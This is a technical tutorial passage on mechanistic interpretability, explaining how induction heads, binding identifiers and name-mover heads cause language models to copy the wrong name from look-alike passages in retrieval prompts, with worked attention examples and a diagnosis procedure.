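# How induction and retrieval heads copy the wrong entity from look-alike passages

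## The error and the terms needed to describe it

Language models often answer questions from documents that someone has put into the prompt, rather than from what they learned in training. One mistake they make there is to answer with a name from the wrong document, usually one worded much like the document that holds the answer. Here is an invented case, small enough to take apart:

```
The Halden Observatory was founded by Moe.
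The Harlow Observatory was founded by Lang.

Question: Who founded the Halden Observatory?
Answer: The Halden Observatory was founded by
```

The model continues with "Lang". The right answer, "Moe", is in the first line, and finding it only requires noticing that Halden and Harlow are different names. A current model would very probably get a prompt this short right. The error occurs in longer prompts with many such lines, but two lines are enough to explain it.

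The last line of the prompt is a cue. It repeats the wording of the first line up to the name, so the next word has to be the answer and there is a single point at which to measure the model. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) ends its prompts in the same way. Its text hides a sentence giving "the secret code of the river", and the prompt stops just before the number. However, the cue repeats a phrase that already occurs earlier in the prompt with two different endings, which is exactly the condition under which copying could go wrong. Someone diagnosing a real error should therefore use the words the model wrote just before the wrong name instead of inventing a tidier cue.

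### Where the passages come from

Engineers call this setting retrieval-augmented generation, a name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A retriever selects passages from a collection, and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from the question and those passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks. Their retriever turned the question and every chunk into vectors (lists of numbers) and took the five or ten chunks whose vectors best matched the question's.

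A retriever of that kind is likely to return the Harlow sentence along with the Halden one, because both are about who founded an observatory, which is most of what the question is about. So look-alike passages end up in the prompt even when no one puts them there on purpose.

The original system's generator read each passage separately with the question, and the system then combined the resulting probabilities. Many later systems put all the passages into one prompt, as in the Halden example, so "Moe" and "Lang" compete within a single run of the model.

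### What happens between the prompt and the answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example treats every word as one token, but real tokenizers can split a word or number into several. The four-digit codes in Liu's prompts took five tokens in two of the model families and three in the other two. A long surname may also take several tokens, in which case the relevant token is the first one that differs between the two names.

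The model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because layers pass information to one another only by writing to it and reading from it. At the last token of the prompt, "by", the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model outputs "Lang" because "Lang" has the highest logit.

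The natural measure of the error is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It is negative whenever "Lang" has a higher logit than "Moe". Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit difference can be split into a contribution from each part of the network, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Analysts usually hold one normalisation step fixed to do this. They can then use the contributions to find which part of the model favoured "Lang".

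At the start, the vector at "by" contains nothing about Moe or Lang. Attention heads bring that information over. A layer has many heads working in parallel, and each one moves information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to that of the current token. To do so, a head computes three vectors from each token by multiplying its residual stream by three learned matrices. The query at the current token and the key at an earlier token determine how much weight the earlier token gets. The value is what the head carries over from it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced this architecture, the transformer, gave the rule in matrix form. For a single current token with query $q$ it reads:

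$$
\text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}
$$

Here $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The score $s_j$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. The middle expression is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and the weights add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

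Now suppose that a head at the final "by" has only three earlier tokens to attend to: "Moe", "Lang" and "Question". The vectors have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$. In this example, the first entry means "comes right after *founded by*", the second "in a sentence about Halden", the third "in a sentence about Harlow" and the fourth "something else". (Entries in a real model have no such labels.) The query is $(4,2,0,0)$, which gives the phrase twice as much weight as the name Halden.

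| Token | Key | $q\cdot k$ | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| Lang | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 |
| Question | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

The attention margin is the evidence's score minus a rival's score before softmax, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in this table. The evidence mass is the share of attention on the evidence after softmax, which is 0.705 here. The margin alone determines the ratio between the two names' weights ($e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1). Adding more rivals lowers the evidence mass without changing that ratio.

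Suppose next that this head copies, so that attending to a name with full weight would add 4 to that name's logit. The head then adds 2.82 to the logit of "Moe" and 1.04 to the logit of "Lang", which moves the logit difference by 1.78 in the right direction. Even when the head works as we would want, it also raises the wrong name's logit.

Suppose we change one number in the query, making it $(4,0,0,0)$, so that it carries the phrase but no information about Halden. Both names now score 2 and each gets a weight of 0.468, so the head contributes nothing to the logit difference. Any slight advantage for "Lang" elsewhere, such as a preference for later sentences, then determines the answer.

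An attention head performs a matching step, which chooses the tokens to read from, and a copying step, which determines what the head does with the information it reads. Elhage and colleagues point out that these steps are independent, so either can fail while the other works. The set of matrices behind the matching step is called the QK (query-key) circuit, and the set behind the copying step is called the OV (output-value) circuit. In the altered example, the copying step works correctly and the error is entirely in the matching step.

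### The evidence passage and its rivals

The evidence passage is the passage in the prompt that contains the correct answer, here the Halden sentence. The key name is the name the question asks about, here "Halden", which distinguishes the evidence passage from the others. A look-alike passage shares wording with the evidence passage or the question but gives a different entity as the answer.

Look-alikes differ in how much of the key name they share, but papers tend to call them all "distractors". The table gives one example of each kind. Its last column shows how many consecutive words match the cue, counting backwards from the answer.

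| Passage | Wording | Words agreeing with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence passage | The Halden Observatory was founded by Moe | 6 |
| Same-format rival | The Harlow Observatory was founded by Lang | 4 |
| Rival with a partly shared name | The East Halden Observatory was founded by Lang | 5 |
| Same-key rival | The Halden Observatory was founded by Lang | 6 |

A same-format rival shares the true record's sentence template but has a different key name. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, built prompts almost entirely from such sentences. They asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character from fantasy novels, and surrounded the true record with 299 others of the form "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", each about somebody clearly different, so only the character's name identifies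 the right record.

For the partly shared name, Ghaffari and colleagues kept the template and used characters with the same surname: Robert, Renly and Joffrey Baratheon. Each record is accurate but describes a character the question doesn't ask about, so matching only the surname leads to a wrong castle. In the running example, the partly shared name is "East Halden".

A same-key rival gives a different answer for the same key name, so the prompt contradicts itself. Without further evidence, such as a date or a source, "Lang" is as well supported as "Moe", and the output can hardly be called a copying error. Liu's prompts contain both sorts of rival. The filler sentences draw their keys at random from 51 nouns, so some of them happen to give the river a second code. Liu counts these by regenerating each prompt from its random seed, so contradictions can be analysed separately from sentences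 that share only the format. Since nothing in the wording marks one river code as the true one, a model that splits its probability between two such codes is responding sensibly to the text, even though the scoring counts this as a loss.

The first step in diagnosing a wrong answer is therefore to read the passage the wrong name came from and decide which row of the table that passage belongs to. The running example covers the same-format rival, where the prompt does determine the answer but the model still gets it wrong.

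### Four routes to "Lang"

The output "Lang" does not reveal how it came about. At least four routes lead there.

The first is a phrase match. The words "Observatory was founded by" occur twice before the cue, once followed by "Moe" and once by "Lang". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their copying of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Such heads could supply either name. If the match covers only the shared words, it does not favor Moe over Lang.

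A model might also match on content but mix up which entities belong together. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of a text that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks for Bob's city. These pairings exist only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned them in training and has to represent them as it reads. This internal link is usually called binding. In the Halden prompt, the model has to bind Halden to Moe and Harlow to Lang. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways to retrieve a bound entity: by the pair's place in the list, by the name in the question, and by a direct pointer to the answer. Rewording the Harlow sentence as "Lang set up the Harlow Observatory" would remove the matching phrase, but the model could still mix up the pairs.

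Models also have a general tendency to favour words already in the prompt, called contextual entrainment. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), this effect does not require a repeated phrase. It would make "Lang" more likely even if the second sentence read "Lang retired to Harlow". But "Moe" is in the prompt too, so contextual entrainment can explain why "Lang" became a candidate more easily than why the model chose it over "Moe".

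In the last route, the wrong answer comes from facts stored in the model's weights, not from the passages. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studies what happens when a stored fact and the prompt disagree, using prompts that state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. The paper treats this conflict separately from contradictions between passages. The Halden Observatory is invented, so the weights should hold nothing about its founder. For a real institution they might, which can be checked by deleting the passages and asking again. If the model still answers "Lang", it did not need the look-alike passage to produce that answer.

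These routes can operate together. Each may add a little to the logit for "Lang", so it is useful to ask how much the phrase match contributed.

### The order of the diagnosis

Once the check for memory has come back clean, the work goes as follows.

1. Predict what copying would do. For the prompt at hand, write down the name that a pure phrase match would favour and the name that a correct link would favour. A prompt on which both favour the same name cannot separate the two explanations.
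2. Build test passages that differ from the original in one respect at a time: the key name, the template, the order of the passages, the answer.
3. Find the heads that, at the point where the name is due, attend to a name in the passages and copy it. Researchers call these retrieval heads.
4. Measure the attention margin and the evidence mass in those heads, on prompts where the model answers correctly and on prompts where it fails.
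5. Put "Lang" into the prompt without the matching phrase, to see how much of its score comes from mere presence.
6. Intervene on the heads and see whether the answer changes.

The first two steps and the fifth work on any model that accepts a prompt. The others require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as a service generally do not provide. Without that access, investigators can find which wording triggers the error but not what inside the model produces it. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own tests on hosted models.

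Step 6 is the easiest to skip, because a head that attends to "Lang" just as the model writes "Lang" already looks like an explanation. The attention could instead be a by-product of another computation that had already selected the name. Liu measured attention and error in the same runs but did not intervene on the attention, and so describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

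## What an induction head copies when two passages share a phrase

The first step in the diagnosis is to predict which name a pure phrase match would favour at the final "by". The answer depends on how an induction head picks the token it copies, above all on how much of the preceding text it compares.

### Two heads in sequence

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. To attend to "Moe" because "by" came before it, the induction head needs "Moe" to hold a record of the preceding word, and the vector a token starts out with contains no such record. A previous-token head supplies it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the circuit into five computations, which run like this on the Halden prompt:

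1. In an early layer, the previous-token head attends from every token to the token just before it. From "Moe" it attends to "by", and from "Lang" it attends to the other "by".
2. The same head copies what it read into the residual stream. "Moe" now carries the mark "after *by*", and so does "Lang".
3. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the final "by" from the current token, its keys from the marks and its values from the names themselves.
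4. The query "by" matches every key that carries the mark "by", so the head attends to "Moe" and to "Lang".
5. The head writes what it read to the output, which raises the logits of both names.

Olsson and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head computes its keys (K) from what an earlier head wrote. It explains why their one-layer models never formed induction heads. To test this, they changed the architecture so that each key combined a token with the one before it, which does the previous-token head's job without a second layer. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement in using earlier text that only deeper models had shown. GPT-2 appears to have a second way to do the same thing, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head attends one position further along. On the Halden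 prompt, both versions lead to the same two names.

If nothing else contributes to the score, the match between the current token $x_t$ and a candidate $x_j$ comes down to

$$
s_{t,j}= e(x_t)^{\top}\,W\,e(x_{j-1})
$$

where $e(x)$ is the starting vector of token $x$ and $W$ combines the weights of the two heads. In an induction head, $W$ gives a high score when the two vectors belong to the same token. The candidate itself, $x_j$, does not appear in the formula. Only the word before it does, and that word is "by" for both names, so "Moe" and "Lang" get exactly the same score.

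The prompt contains a token that distinguishes the two passages, but it comes too early. "Halden" is four tokens before the end of the cue, and a one-token match on it leads only to earlier mentions of Halden. Each is followed by "Observatory", which is also in the Harlow sentence. When the model has to predict a name, the current token is "by", and the match on "Halden" has not helped choose one.

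### How far back the match has to reach

Suppose now that a head compares more than one token. Let $\ell$ be the length of a candidate's match with the cue, which is 6 for "Moe" and 4 for "Lang", as in the earlier table of rivals. A head that requires a match of $n$ tokens accepts a candidate when $\ell \ge n$, so it accepts "Moe" and rejects "Lang" only if

$$
\ell(\text{Lang}) < n \le \ell(\text{Moe}),\qquad\text{that is}\qquad 4<n\le 6 .
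$$

To copy from the right passage, the head must match at least one more token than the look-alike shares with the cue. Matching "by", "was founded by" or even "Observatory was founded by" is not enough. If the look-alike is about the East Halden Observatory, the match must extend back to the sixth word from the end, "The". A same-key look-alike also matches all 6 tokens, so no match length can tell the two passages apart.

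The required length depends on how many words separate the key name from the answer, which varies a lot with the phrasing. In the table, the evidence passage and the competing passage in the same format both use the cue's wording, except in the last row, where they keep their original wording.

| Cue | Wording shared with the rival, up to the answer | Match needed |
|---|---|---|
| The Halden Observatory was founded by | Observatory was founded by | 5 tokens |
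| The founder of the Halden Observatory was | Observatory was | 3 tokens |
| Founder of Halden: | the colon | 2 tokens |
| It was founded by | was founded by | no length works |

In the last row, a model that has already named the observatory in one sentence will naturally write "It" in the next, so matching the phrase can no longer distinguish the passages.

A real head probably doesn't apply a strict cut-off. A simple alternative is a head that makes one comparison per position and adds up the results:

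$$
s_{t,j}=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} e(x_{t-k})^{\top}\,W_k\,e(x_{j-1-k})
$$

When this head compares "Moe" with "Lang", the terms for "by", "founded", "was" and "Observatory" are identical and cancel. The attention margin that remains is

$$
e(\text{Halden})^{\top}\,W_4\,\big(e(\text{Halden})-e(\text{Harlow})\big)
$$

so the whole difference rests on the comparison four tokens before the end. If every exact match adds 1 to the score, "Moe" scores 5 and "Lang" scores 4, and "Moe" gets 2.7 times the attention. If the comparison is loose enough for "Harlow" to earn 0.6 against "Halden", the margin drops to 0.4 and the ratio to about 1.5.

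A head that compares five tokens also needs more help from earlier layers. "Moe" has to carry information about "Halden", five tokens back, and so does the final "by". Olsson and colleagues describe more elaborate induction heads in which earlier heads move information into the query as well as the key. Adding information about "Halden" to "Moe" is already close to binding.

Some evidence suggests that heads in a larger model attend more to tokens that follow longer matches. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, on passages from four novels. He compared the attention a token received with the head's average attention at the same distance. Tokens that followed a one-token match got 1.71 times the average, those after a two-token match 3.80 times, and those after a match of three or more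 4.6 times. Most of the increase came with the second matching token. Among 13 heads that consistently copied from far back in the text, going from two matching tokens to three or more raised the preference for tokens after a match in seven heads, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one.

These numbers can't settle the Halden case, though, because the match is four tokens long for "Lang" and six for "Moe", and both lengths fall into Oskin's top category. Based on his results, such heads would likely attend strongly to both names. Whether they would attend more to "Moe" depends on the effect of the fifth token, which he did not measure separately.

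### Scoring the matching step and the copying step

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence of tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In copying, its output raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The sequence is random because in ordinary prose a head could attend to a likely next word for some unrelated reason.

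The prefix-matching score measures the first property as an average attention weight. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a version with only two copies of the sequence, which is easy to write down. If the sequence has $L$ tokens and $A_{t,j}$ is the head's attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$, then

$$
\text{score}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}A_{L+i,\;i+1}
$$

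For the text "cup fern nine cup fern nine", the score averages the attention weights from the second "cup" to the first "fern" and from the second "fern" to the first "nine". A score near 1 means the head gives nearly all its attention to the token that induction would copy. Chen and colleagues average the score over 100 random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens repeated four times.

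In the test's short random sequences, almost every token occurs only once per copy, so matching a single token is enough to find the right place. A head that compares one token will therefore score nearly the same as a head that compares six, although only the second can tell "Moe" from "Lang". Anyone who selects heads by this score still has to test them on look-alike passages.

Olsson and colleagues measure copying by converting the head's output directly into logits and comparing how much it raises the attended token with how much it raises the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. Heads that score high on prefix matching often score high on copying too, but not always. One head in their largest model scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores. If such a head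 attends to "Lang", it makes "Lang" less likely, so attention to the wrong name does not prove that a head promoted it.

### How strong the evidence is

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and claim that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text. They measure this ability by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. A diagnosis of the Halden error depends only on the weaker claim that such heads exist and influence the output.

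The evidence that induction heads let a model use earlier text is strongest for small models with only attention layers. When researchers removed heads one at a time from these models, they found that almost all of this ability came from induction heads. In small models that also have MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately, the removals clearly showed that induction heads contribute to the ability but only suggested that they contribute most of it. The researchers did not remove heads from the full-size models, where the evidence is mainly correlational: induction heads appear in the same short stretch of training in which the models abruptly get better at using earlier text.

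One of their examples looks a lot like the Halden error. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" both times before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". After the stretch of training in which induction heads form, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" there because it predicted "Dursley" again. The researchers chose this single passage for illustration, but it shows a one-token match supplying the wrong surname.

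Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tried to find out how much text such heads compare. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues print with their paper, he describes two-layer attention-only models in which Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with those of an idealised rule. Redwood then measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head was recovered by the rule. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches and the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token matches recovered a further 10%.

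These rules don't explain the remaining quarter. But a one-token match on "by" and a two-token match on "founded by" both treat "Moe" and "Lang" alike, so most of what these small heads do would not help a model choose between them on the Halden prompt. Larger models have more layers for building longer comparisons, but Redwood's figures can't be used to estimate how often they do so.

### When the match is right and the copy is wrong

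Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on a task with the same shape as the Halden prompt. The model received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and had to give that character's label. For a while its accuracy stayed at about 50%, because it had learned that the answer was one of the two labels but not how to tell which. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

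Ablation experiments showed that matching and copying rely on different first-layer heads. Removing the three previous-token heads barely changed accuracy (99.85%) when the second layer's attention pattern was kept as it had been, but lowered it to 69.87% when the pattern could change and the values were kept instead. Removing the other five first-layer heads gave the reverse result, with 34.27% accuracy when the pattern was kept and 99.32% when the values were kept. The previous-token heads therefore matter for where the induction head attends, and the other heads matter for what it reads there.

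They then tested copying alone. They left one second-layer head switched on at a time and forced all its attention onto the correct label, so a perfect copier would never make a mistake. The strongest head came close, with 58 errors in 78,400 sequences, but one of the weaker heads was right only 70.7% of the time. The strongest head made most of its few mistakes on two of the five labels, and two other heads almost never got those labels wrong.

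This tiny model has only five labels to copy, whereas a language model copies from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A larger vocabulary seems to make copying harder. Singh and colleagues found that adding labels delayed learning of the copying step but did not affect the matching step. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that standard transformers fail a simple copying task when the vocabulary is large, and traced the problem to the final layer that produces the logits. Models often need to copy, since by their count about 60% of the tokens in one widely used training corpus have already appeared in the same 4,000-token stretch. In the Halden prompt, a head could therefore attend equally to both names and still raise the logit for "Lang" more because it copies that token better.

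Chen and colleagues reached a related conclusion by changing the training data. They estimated which training examples contributed most to an induction head, then retrained small models from the open Pythia family with extra copies of those examples. They chose the examples either by their effect on the head's prefix matching alone or by their effect on how strongly the head raised the token it should copy. The examples chosen by prefix matching strengthened induction less, so a prefix-matching score misses part of what makes an induction head.

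The prefix-matching score is still a good way to tell that an induction head has formed. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues removed the head and recorded how far the correct token's logit fell on a copying task with random tokens. That drop closely followed the score throughout training. But the score is a poor substitute for measuring what the head does to "Moe" and "Lang" in a particular prompt.

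### Matches that are not exact

The circuit described so far compares exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues also found heads in their 40-layer model that pass the strict test on random text but match more loosely on real text. One of them attends to the matching word in another language when the text contains a translation. They tested another on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind, often skipping lines of a different kind that shared a word.

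The researchers offer these hand-picked examples as a sign of what induction heads can do. Looser matching could help with look-alike passages by connecting "set up" in a question with "founded" in a passage. But it could also confuse Halden with Harlow, because both are names of observatories, and a head that compares kinds of words is less likely to keep them apart than one that compares exact tokens.

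Looser matching also matters for names that span several tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models copy by two routes in parallel. Token induction heads, described above, copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy a whole word or name at once. To find concept induction heads, the researchers took a sequence of random tokens ending in a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and repeated the whole sequence. They recorded each head's output just before the repeated word and inserted it into a run in which the first copy of the sequence had been scrambled. If this made "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word, because an ordinary induction head needs to predict only the next token, "w".

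If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads tend to attend to the first token, "window", and concept heads to the last, "ane". Switching off the concept heads in Llama-2-7b hurt translation and the listing of synonyms and antonyms, while switching off the token heads ruined its copying of nonsense. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either change, since either kind of head can do it. With 32 token heads switched off, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. Results were similar in two of the other three models and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

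Suppose the wrong founder is called "Langstrom", which takes two tokens, "Lang" and "strom". Concept heads are more likely to attend to "strom", so an investigator who measures attention only to "Lang" will tend to miss them. The model still chooses between the founders at the first token where their names differ. Once it has written "Lang", the phrase "by Lang" occurs only in the Harlow sentence, so even a one-token match leads to "strom". If the right founder were "Langley", also beginning with "Lang", the choice would come one token later and the match would have to be one token longer.

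Oskin found that exact matching does not fully explain which earlier passage a head copies from. He took 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current token and compared them with a simple rule that picks the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The heads and the rule picked the same place about half the time. In roughly 10% of the cases where the heads made a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In 78 to 80% of those, the token just before the place the heads picked did not match the token just before the current one. In one example, the heads continued "to pay the" by copying "coach" from after "to tell the" in the same scene of a novel.

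The 78 to 80% applies to only about 8% of the heads' predictions. Oskin selected these for disagreeing with the longest match, which makes a short match likely from the start, and he did not measure how common short matches are among all the candidates. The current token, "the" in that example, always matched because he considered only earlier occurrences of it. He also looked at cases where the heads were right, so his figures don't show how often the same kind of choice leads to a wrong name. For the Halden prompt, they do show that a head can prefer one of two places that both follow "by" for reasons other than match length, such as the scene or the subject, which could favour "Moe" as easily as "Lang".

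### What to expect from look-alike passages

An induction head that compares up to four tokens attends equally to "Moe" and "Lang", as the earlier query with no information about Halden did. When several look-alikes give the same wrong name, the head favours that name. For example, if another sentence says that Lang founded the Hadley Observatory, the head has three equal matches, two of which are "Lang". Assuming, as before, that full attention adds 4 to a logit, the head adds 2.67 to the logit for "Lang" and 1.33 to the logit for "Moe".

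Two more predictions follow from the exact circuit. Rewording the Harlow sentence so that "Lang" no longer follows "by" should remove Lang's advantage. Changing "Harlow" to a very different name, such as "Zurich", should not affect a head that never compares that far back. If the error becomes rarer with "Zurich", then something in the model is comparing the key names, and "Halden" and "Harlow" are too similar for it to distinguish reliably.

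All of this assumes that the model has just written words that also appear in the passages, but often it has not. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model is about to give only a name, the current token is the colon. The earlier colon comes after "Question" and is followed by "Who", so a one-token match would make "Who" more likely. If the model writes "Its founder was", the match on "was" leads to "founded". Neither match leads to "Moe" or "Lang". To answer correctly, the model must instead find the founder with heads that attend to an answer because of what the question asks for.

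Models can find an item from a description that shares no content words with the passage, at least over short distances. Oskin hid an item in a long text along with three decoys in the same format, then asked about it either by name or by such a description. When the item was about a thousand tokens back, the descriptions worked at least nine times in ten. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they almost never worked in any model he tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. Exact names still worked about nine times in ten on Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens and on the 70-billion-parameter model at 128,000. These are older open models, and newer ones may do better.

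The form of the answer therefore matters when diagnosing the error. A model that replies in a full sentence creates the phrase match by repeating the passage's wording, which doesn't happen when it replies with only a name. If "Lang" appears in both kinds of reply, a match on "founded by" cannot be the whole explanation.

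## How a model ties each name to its own passage

"Moe" and "Lang" match equally well on "was founded by", yet a current model would very probably still answer "Moe". By the time a copying head attends to the token "Moe", earlier layers have added information about Halden to that token's vector, which distinguishes it from "Lang". Attention can move this information from "Halden" to "Moe" because "Halden" comes first in the sentence, and a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

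### A copying head that other heads steer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, analyzed how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, finishes sentences such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a drink to". The right word is "Mary", and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of such sentences.

Three heads near the output, which the researchers call name movers, do most of the copying. Their copying step is nearly perfect. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name landed among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. A name mover therefore promotes whichever name it attends to, and other heads steer its attention:

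1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" or to the token just after it. They record where the earlier "John" stands. Two of them are induction heads, whose output here serves as a pointer to a position instead of a guess at the next word.
2. At the final "to", a group called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attends to the second "John" and picks up that record.
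3. These heads write into the name movers' queries, which lowers the name movers' attention to "John".
4. The name movers attend to "Mary", the name that remains, and copy it.

The S-inhibition heads write two signals. One amounts to "avoid the word John" and the other to "avoid the name in that position". Wang and colleagues separated them by taking these heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into the original run. The logit difference came close to

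$$
2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}
$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the signal names an unrelated person. Position matters more than the word. With both signals inverted, the measured logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. So heads that copy perfectly well will produce the wrong name, about as strongly as they produced the right one, if they get the wrong directions.

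This circuit excludes a repeated name. The researchers exploited that by adding a short sentence about Mary, the right name, between the two mentions of John, so that both names were repeated. The model then preferred "John" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. In the Halden prompt neither founder is repeated, so such a circuit has nothing to exclude. Another sentence mentioning Moe, such as "Moe retired in 1931", might push the model towards "Lang", but this extrapolates from a small model and a different kind of sentence.

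*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that largely the same name movers and induction heads also work on a task about coloured objects. The inhibition heads are active too, but their signal is noisy and doesn't help the name movers find the answer. Intervening to make the model behave as it does on the Mary sentences greatly raised its accuracy, so here too the fault was in the signal directing the copying heads, not in the heads themselves.

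### Labels that mark which words belong together

Answering a question about Halden depends on the binding between "Halden" and "Moe", so ruling out a repeated name isn't enough. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models bind two words by attaching the same abstract label, a binding identifier, to both. The label depends on the pair's number, not on the words. To answer a question about an entity, the model looks for the attribute with the entity's label.

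They also proposed that the label is simply a vector added to the token's own:

$$
\text{vector at "Halden"}=f_E(\text{Halden})+b_E(0),\qquad \text{vector at "Moe"}=f_A(\text{Moe})+b_A(0)
$$

"Harlow" and "Lang" would then carry $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$. The difference $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$ is easy to estimate, even though $b_A(0)$ can't be read off directly. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the second attribute over many prompts and subtracted the average at the first attribute, so that the particular words cancelled out.

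The researchers swapped the two attributes' labels, without changing the words, by adding that difference to the first attribute and subtracting it from the second. They tested this on LLaMA-30b with prompts that placed two people in the capitals of two countries. The table gives the share of questions the model answered according to the text.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
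|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of labels makes the model answer with the other person's city almost every time. Swapping both sets restores the original pairing. Random vectors of the same size have almost no effect. On the Halden prompt, swapping the labels of "Moe" and "Lang" should make the model answer "Lang", even though the text still credits Moe.

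Labels can also fail without tampering if two of them are too similar. Feng and Steinhardt set the labels by hand and found that accuracy fell to about 50% when the two were close together and recovered when they were far apart. A model with two close labels would pick "Moe" or "Lang" about equally often, even if the rival were the Zurich Observatory, because the labels do not depend on the names. They also found that attributes that seemed to come later in the prompt got higher probability regardless of which person the question was about, which slightly favours "Lang".

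The experiments used two or three pairs, mostly with one-token attributes. Models don't always use this mechanism. On a multiple-choice task, a fine-tuned model linked each answer letter directly to its option, without a separate label.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how an attention head could use such labels. The model gives each entity an ordering identifier, which marks it as the first or second of its kind regardless of the word. One copy of the identifier, the address, is stored at the token to be recalled, along with the information to retrieve. Another copy, the pointer, is stored at the token that does the recalling. When the pointer and address match, the head attends to the address's location (the matching step) and brings the information forward (the copying step). In the Halden prompt, "Moe" would hold the address "first founder" and the final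 "by" would hold the pointer "first". If the pointer were "second" instead, the head would still match and copy correctly, but it would return "Lang".

*Slot Machines* (2026) found that the tokens of a second entity also carry information about the entity before it. A simple linear readout can recover the answers to direct factual questions from that information, but open models don't use it to answer them. Finding traces of Halden at the token "Lang" would therefore not show that the model had bound Lang to Halden.

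### Three ways to find the bound name again

Labelling pairs by their order works well with two or three sentences. But retrieval systems often supply ten or more passages, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order becomes unreliable in longer lists. Models compensate with two other methods. On a question about Halden, the three methods work as follows.

In positional retrieval, the model stores the position of the Halden sentence in the list and retrieves the founder from that position. In lexical retrieval, it stores the name "Halden" and looks for the founder bound to that name. In reflexive retrieval, it stores a pointer to "Moe" itself.

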